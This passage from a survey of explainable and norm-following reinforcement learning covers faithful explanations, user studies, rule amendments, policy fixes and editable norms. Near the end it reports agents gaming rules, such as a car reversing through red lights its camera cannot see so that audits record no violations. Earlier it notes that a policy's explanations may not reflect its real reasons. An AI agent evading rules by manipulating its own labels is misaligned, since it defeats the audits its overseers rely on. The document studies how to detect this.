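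Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency is also not enough for faithfulness. A policy can decide first and then write a text that fits. A stricter test is to change the stated reason and observe the action. If an engineer replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" in the policy's text, the car should turn right. For the taxi, the engineer could switch off the narrator and replay the same moment without the hurricane. If the taxi now turns towards the hotel, the policy itself responds to the hurricane, but if it still drives west, "because of the hurricane" was not the policy's reason.

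Training models to give better-looking explanations doesn't solve the problem. In *Why2Speak* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a language model's accuracy in naming the type of intervention from 38% to 47%, but the paper warns against taking this as greater faithfulness. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that existing methods often reward a model for agreeing with an external correct answer instead of for giving explanations that match its own behaviour.

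*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, and reports that language models' explanations of themselves do help. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Translate Policy to Language*, apply a similar standard to agents. They trained language models to write explanations that let people and other models predict an agent's decisions more accurately than explanations from earlier training methods did. Prediction is a useful test, but its result, like that of a fidelity test, depends on which cases the evaluator includes. It would reveal that a party robot decides by the seat instead of the guest's age only if the cases included guests who had changed seats.

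### Whether people understand

A faithful explanation can still fail to help people understand an agent. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to pursue four different goals in the game Ms. Pac-Man, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

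| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but their answers based on the sentence were little better than guesses. When they were very confident in those answers, they were right only 21% of the time. The video did best, which also complicates the case for symbols. However, the sentence covered only the next action, while the video showed how the agent might continue, so the difference may be due to the content rather than the medium.

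Explanations in words can work if they cover the right content. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a study in which people answered significantly more questions about a team of agents correctly with the new explanations than with a baseline. For "why not" questions, they read which conditions had been violated in a failed task and then predicted what would happen in another task.

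Measuring trust is a poor substitute for such tests. Winikoff compared contrastive, full and no explanations for a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone, using responses from 104 people. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, but neither led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. A contrastive explanation must also compare the action with the right alternative. One explained why the robot had not tossed the pancake in the air but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. People preferred the full explanation in that scenario, perhaps because they had not expected a toss.

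Merhout and Inclezan surveyed 12 people about the nurse schedules. Nine found the explanation about Howard clear at once, but five wanted more information. The survey didn't test whether anyone could use the explanation to predict another schedule. Neufeld and van Berkel don't report testing the narrator with users. One could test it by showing passengers the explanation for the drive to the shelter and asking where the taxi would go if the storm weakened to rain, or if the nearest safe place were a home at risk of flooding.

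## Keeping rules, labels and policy in agreement after a change

The taxi's explanation for driving to the shelter combines norms, facts and a choice of action. It may be correct today and wrong next month, because the city has amended a norm, someone has replaced a sensor, or the company has retrained the taxi. A rulebook describes a learned policy correctly only under these conditions:

- **Correct labels:** an atom is true whenever the labelling function says so, and false otherwise.
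- **Like behaviour:** if the agent takes the same action in two states with the same atoms, the risk of breaking the rule is the same.
- **Prediction:** the symbolic account of the policy, such as an extracted tree or a set of cited norms, predicts what the policy does next.

One condition can fail while the others hold. Suppose the party robot refuses wine to one adult because of where she is sitting but serves the adult next to her. The labels may be right, and the rule treats the two guests alike, but an account based on age doesn't predict the refusal.

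### States that share their atoms

A state abstraction is a grouping of states that a program treats as one. A rulebook groups states by their atoms, and the icy grid from the discussion of shields shows how this can fail. The rule there is to stay out of one forbidden cell, and the agent slides one cell down in 10% of its attempts to leave an icy cell. If "forbidden" is the only atom, these two cells have the same label:

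| Cell | True atoms | Result of moving up |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2), dry | none | Always (2,3) |
| (3,2), icy | none | (3,3) in 90% of attempts, the forbidden cell in 10% |

Suppose a log contains 90 upward moves from the dry cell and 10 from the icy one. On average, one of the 100 moves ends in the forbidden cell, so a program that reads only the atoms estimates a risk of 1%, which is too high for the dry cell and too low for the icy one. If a retrained policy makes half of its upward moves from the icy cell, the rate rises to 5%, although the rule, the labels and the grid have not changed.

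Bisimulation is a strict test of whether states can be safely grouped. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same atoms and every action has the same probability of leading from either state into each group of bisimilar states. A program can find these groups by first grouping states that have the same atoms, then repeatedly splitting any group whose members differ in where their actions lead, until no group needs splitting.

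Adding an atom for "ice" would separate the two cells in the table. But (3,2) and (3,3) would still share a label, even though a slide from (3,3) ends on ice and a slide from (3,2) ends in the forbidden cell. When the program finishes splitting, each of the grid's 12 cells is in its own group, so the exact abstraction is no smaller than the grid.

The test is easier to pass for a fixed policy, because only the policy's own moves count. A policy that stays in the first two columns never enters the forbidden cell, so for this rule its six cells form a single group. Retraining may invalidate this grouping, since the new policy may cross the ice.

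### Symbols that support planning

The robot planning paper *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2014) identifies which symbols an agent needs to plan with a given set of skills, such as "fetch coffee". A symbol is a name for a set of states. For each skill, the agent needs a symbol for the states in which the skill can start, and symbols for working out the skill's image, which is the set of states where the agent may end up. The paper proves that these symbols are necessary and sufficient for planning with those skills.

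A plan is feasible if the agent can start the first skill and if each skill ends only in states where the next one can start. For example, "fetch coffee" always ends with the agent holding coffee, and "deliver coffee" can start wherever the agent holds coffee, so the agent can do them in that order. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (2015) explains that logical operations on symbols correspond to operations on sets, so "holding coffee and in the corridor" refers to the overlap of two sets of states. *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning* (2015) handles uncertain outcomes by using symbols to name probability distributions. These symbols are sufficient to calculate how likely a plan is to succeed.

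These conditions cover only where a skill starts and ends, so they don't guarantee that the symbols can express a "never" rule, which also applies in between. For example, an agent that breaks a vase on its way to the coffee machine still ends up holding coffee. To apply a "never" rule about decorations, the planner needs another symbol for the starting points from which the whole route avoids them.

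The regulator's words may also be useless for planning. A robot can hand a glass to anyone, so "minor" is not a precondition of the skill, and a robot that learned its symbols from its skills would not need to learn this one. Waldner and colleagues contrast planners that learn whatever vocabulary makes planning tractable with their own robot arm, whose vocabulary comes from the legal text. This is why they can trace every verdict to its atoms.

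If the words used in the rules are fixed, the skills can be made to fit them. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) does this by having a robot learn skills from demonstrations. Each skill starts where one given statement is true, such as "the hand is empty", and makes another true, such as "the robot has grasped the stick".

### Amending a rule

Suppose the merchant's ban on taking wood becomes "take wood at most once". If "wood" is short for "at_tree ∧ extract", the formula for a violation changes from ◇wood to ◇(wood ∧ ○◇wood). This short amendment affects every part of the system:

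| Part | What has to change |
|---|---|
| Automaton | It needs an additional state for "has taken one piece". |
| Labels | The atoms are the same, but a false detection now uses up the merchant's allowance. |
| Value estimates | The number of combined states doubles. The old estimates count the first piece as a violation, so the merchant has to learn new ones, and the penalty may need adjusting. |
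| Extracted tree | It needs "has taken one piece" as an input, and someone has to extract it again after retraining. |
| Audit evidence | A program can rescore old traces. A retrained policy needs new runs. |

The amended rule also requires the automaton to reset differently. In the normative restraining bolts of Neufeld and colleagues, the automaton for a simple ban returns to its starting state after each violation. Under the amended rule, the third piece of wood would then carry no penalty, and the merchant would be penalized only for every second piece. The automaton has to return to its previous state instead, as it does for duties that remain in force until a deadline.

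Some of the old evidence remains valid because this amendment only relaxes the rule. Any run that breaks the new rule also breaks the old one, so 300 clean runs under the old rule support the same upper limit of about 1% on the violation rate under the new one, provided the policy hasn't changed. The operator can adopt the amendment immediately and retrain later, losing only some income from wood. If an amendment tightens a rule, a clean record under the old version proves little about the new one. A program can check which case applies by running both automata side by side and searching for a trace that breaks the new rule but not the old one.

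### Changes in the environment, the policy and the vocabulary

When the environment changes, predictions can become wrong even if the labels are still correct. Suppose the ice in the grid gets smoother and the agent slides in 30% of its attempts instead of 10%. The risk of crossing the top row rises from 1% to 9%, but a shield based on the old model still allows the crossing. If the log records 15 slides in 50 attempts, the old figure of 10% is almost certainly wrong.

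Symbols can also lose their meaning in a new environment. *Learning Portable Representations* notes that symbols learned with the method of Konidaris and colleagues are tied to the task where the agent learned them. Hand-written labels that refer to coordinates have the same weakness. A test that makes "office" true at (4,4) gives wrong answers in a building where the office is elsewhere.

Retraining a policy affects the evidence about it even if the rule and the environment stay the same. The new policy may visit places where the detectors are less accurate, so the old error rates may not apply. The fidelity of the extracted tree and the results of sample runs were also measured on the old policy.

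A new rule can also use a term that the system has no way to detect. Suppose the host adds the rule "Don't serve nuts to guests with a nut allergy", but neither the robot nor the labelling function detects allergies. If the program treats a missing fact as false, the rule never applies, and the logs show no violations of it. If the program treats a missing fact as true, the rule applies to every guest, and nobody gets nuts. As with the guests' ages, more training can't fix this.

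Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026), in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, distinguish edits that use the existing vocabulary from edits that extend it. They expect the first kind to work with little or no retraining, while the second may need some. They call grounding failure a central risk, because even a correct edit may change nothing, or change the wrong thing, if its words don't match what the agent can observe. The rule that Waldner and colleagues inserted mid-run used the existing vocabulary.

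### Repairing a policy while it runs

An agent with a restraining bolt needs further training before it can follow a new norm. In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) propose a "policy fix" that keeps an agent running until a retrained policy is ready.

The method needs a model of the environment and a policy that ranks its actions, for example by Q-value. An answer set program plans a few steps ahead, using only the agent's immediate surroundings. For each plan, it checks every way the environment might respond and adds up the penalties in the worst case. The basic policy fix selects the plan with the lowest total and uses the policy's ranking only to break ties. Adam and Eiter call the fix strict if that total is zero. The experiments used a version that weighs penalties against reward, so that the agent doesn't get stuck when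 no plan is free of violations. The agent carries out the first step of the selected plan, and the program plans again.

One of the tests is a game called Gardener, in which the agent crosses a 100-by-100 grid and kills any plant or frog it steps on. In another, a network router decides which data to keep in its memory. The new norms forbid it from keeping low-priority data too long or deleting high-priority data too soon. The router's original policy was a standard one, not a trained one.

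| Test | Original policy | With policy fix |
|---|---|---|
| Gardener, 1,000 plants | 11.2 plants killed | 2.7 plants killed |
| Gardener, 250 plants and 250 frogs | 6.8 killed | 1.7 killed |
| Pac-Man, four ghosts, ban on eating them | 2.28 ghosts eaten per game, 81% of games won | 0.03 ghosts eaten per game, 88% won |
| Router, five scenarios together | 5,290 low-priority and 287 high-priority violations | 370 low-priority and 88 high-priority violations |

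The drop in Pac-Man's average score, from 2,581 to 2,212, was smaller than the value of the ghosts it no longer ate. Planning ahead also helped it win. With a horizon of one step, which Adam and Eiter consider equivalent to the earlier normative supervisor, it ate 0.09 ghosts per game and won 78% of games. On the router, all the remaining high-priority violations came from one scenario, in which there was more high-priority data than the memory could hold.

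Unpredictable surroundings make planning much slower. In Gardener with frogs, planning four steps ahead took about half a second per move. Planning six steps ahead with a wider view took 6.5 seconds but saved hardly any more plants and frogs.

*OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) extended policy fixes to agents with neural networks, describing this as teaching them norms "on the fly". Neufeld and colleagues say the method builds policy fixes directly into the network's policy. They note that, like the original method, it requires an abstract model of the environment and handles only duties that hold at every moment. It therefore can't add a deadline, such as eating a ghost before reaching 100 points. The two planning methods in their Pac-Man comparison were probably policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL.

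### Editing the rulebook directly

Khandelwal and colleagues want to handle most changes without planning or retraining. They store the requirements in a knowledge graph, a network of facts and relations that people can edit. The requirements include hard constraints, soft preferences and rules about when an action is applicable. At each step, a shield looks up the constraints and removes the forbidden actions, and the policy chooses among the rest, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Suppose a policy serves wine 70% of the time, serves juice 20% of the time and moves on 10% of the time. If the host bans wine, the probabilities become 67% for juice and 33% for moving on.

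The edit works immediately, but the proportions come from a policy that never learned what to do without wine. If the host bans all three actions, no action is left to choose. Preferences are harder to edit because, in the main proposal, they reduce the reward, which has no effect on a trained policy until someone fine-tunes it. Khandelwal and colleagues also suggest reweighting the allowed actions directly, which would take effect immediately. They present no experiments but propose measuring success without retraining, violations, and how quickly performance recovers with limited fine-tuning.

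Frequent edits lead to conflicts between old and new rules. In defeasible deontic logic, the author has to settle these by stating priorities. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, instead derive the result from the order and scope of people's statements. In their example, a woman called Karli tells an assistant what it may do with her medical records:

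| Statements | Result |
|---|---|
| A ban, then a permission for part of what it covers ("You may tell my husband about my prescriptions") | The permission is an exception to the ban |
| A permission, then a ban that covers all of it | The ban cancels the permission |
| A broad permission and a narrower ban, in either order | The ban is an exception to the permission |
| A permission and a ban that overlap only partly, in either order | The ban applies where they overlap |

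The program also needs a default for actions nobody has mentioned. Olson and colleagues recommend forbidding sensitive actions, such as sharing personal information, and allowing simple ones, such as walking. For the party robot, this would mean serving nuts only to guests who have said they can eat them.

They tested the approach with SocialBot, a dialogue agent that answers questions about users' likes and dislikes. It responded correctly in all 1,536 synthetic dialogues, which covered every type of conflict. This is a good result for consistency, but the test involved only one kind of action and simple sentences. SocialBot also has no learned policy, and it treats an obligation as only a permission, so Karli's order "You must share my health conditions with my children" allows it to answer the children's questions but doesn't make it contact them.

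Rules sometimes change without an announcement. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), agents infer norms by watching others. Each agent assigns a probability to every possible norm and raises a norm's probability when others act against their own interests in a way that norm would explain. This method suits customs better than laws, since an agent that learned from tailgating drivers on German motorways might conclude that there was no rule about keeping a safe distance.

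### Satisfying the label but missing the purpose

An agent can technically comply with a rule by influencing the labels. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a car did this when it reversed through red lights. The rule exists to prevent collisions, and reversing through a junction is probably even more dangerous than driving forwards through it.

An audit that uses the car's own labels would miss the red lights the car reverses through, because its camera doesn't face them. Suppose the car comes to 100 red lights, reverses through 60 and stops at 40, and its camera detects 95% of the lights it faces. The log then contains 38 red lights and no violations. An independent camera at the junctions would record 100 red lights and 60 violations. Even without that camera, an auditor who knows the route could notice that the log shows the rule applying 38 times when it should have applied about 95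 times.

A narrowly defined atom can also let a policy satisfy a rule without achieving the rule's purpose. If the robot arm's ban on the centre cell covered only the cube's centre, training on that rule would not teach the policy to keep the cube's corners out.

A policy can also miss the purpose of the rules when every label is right. Adam and Eiter give the example of a car that follows all traffic rules but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Comparing the car's traces with the rulebook wouldn't reveal the problem, because no rule covers it, so the operator would probably learn of it from cyclists.

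### What programs can detect and what people have to decide

Programs can already detect many disagreements, if the logs contain enough information. People still have to decide what a discrepancy means:

| Disagreement | What a program can check | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A rule uses a word that nothing detects | Whether every atom has a labelling function, and whether it is ever true in the logs | What the word means physically |
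| An amendment turns lawful runs into violations | Whether any trace breaks only the new rule | Whether the authors intended this |
| A label has become unreliable | Whether two independent sensors still agree | Which sensor is right, and whether the definition still fits |
| States with the same atoms behave differently | Whether the outcome of an action depends on anything besides the atoms | Whether the difference needs a new atom |
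| An extracted tree no longer matches the policy | Fidelity on runs of the new policy | Which unusual situations to test |
| The policy evades a rule | Whether the rule applies less often than before | Whether this is evasion or good driving |

The last check can raise false alarms, because a car may meet fewer red lights after learning a route with fewer junctions. The check on sensors can miss errors that both sensors share.

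People are also needed when a program's answer is consistent but may not be what the author meant. In one of SocialBot's test dialogues, Plato says he likes juice and soda. He then says, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates," and then, "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the test's correct answer is "I can't say." The permission covers juice for everyone and the ban covers all drinks for Socrates, so they overlap only partly and the ban applies. But Plato may have meant juice as an exception for Socrates too, and SocialBot would have to ask him to find out.
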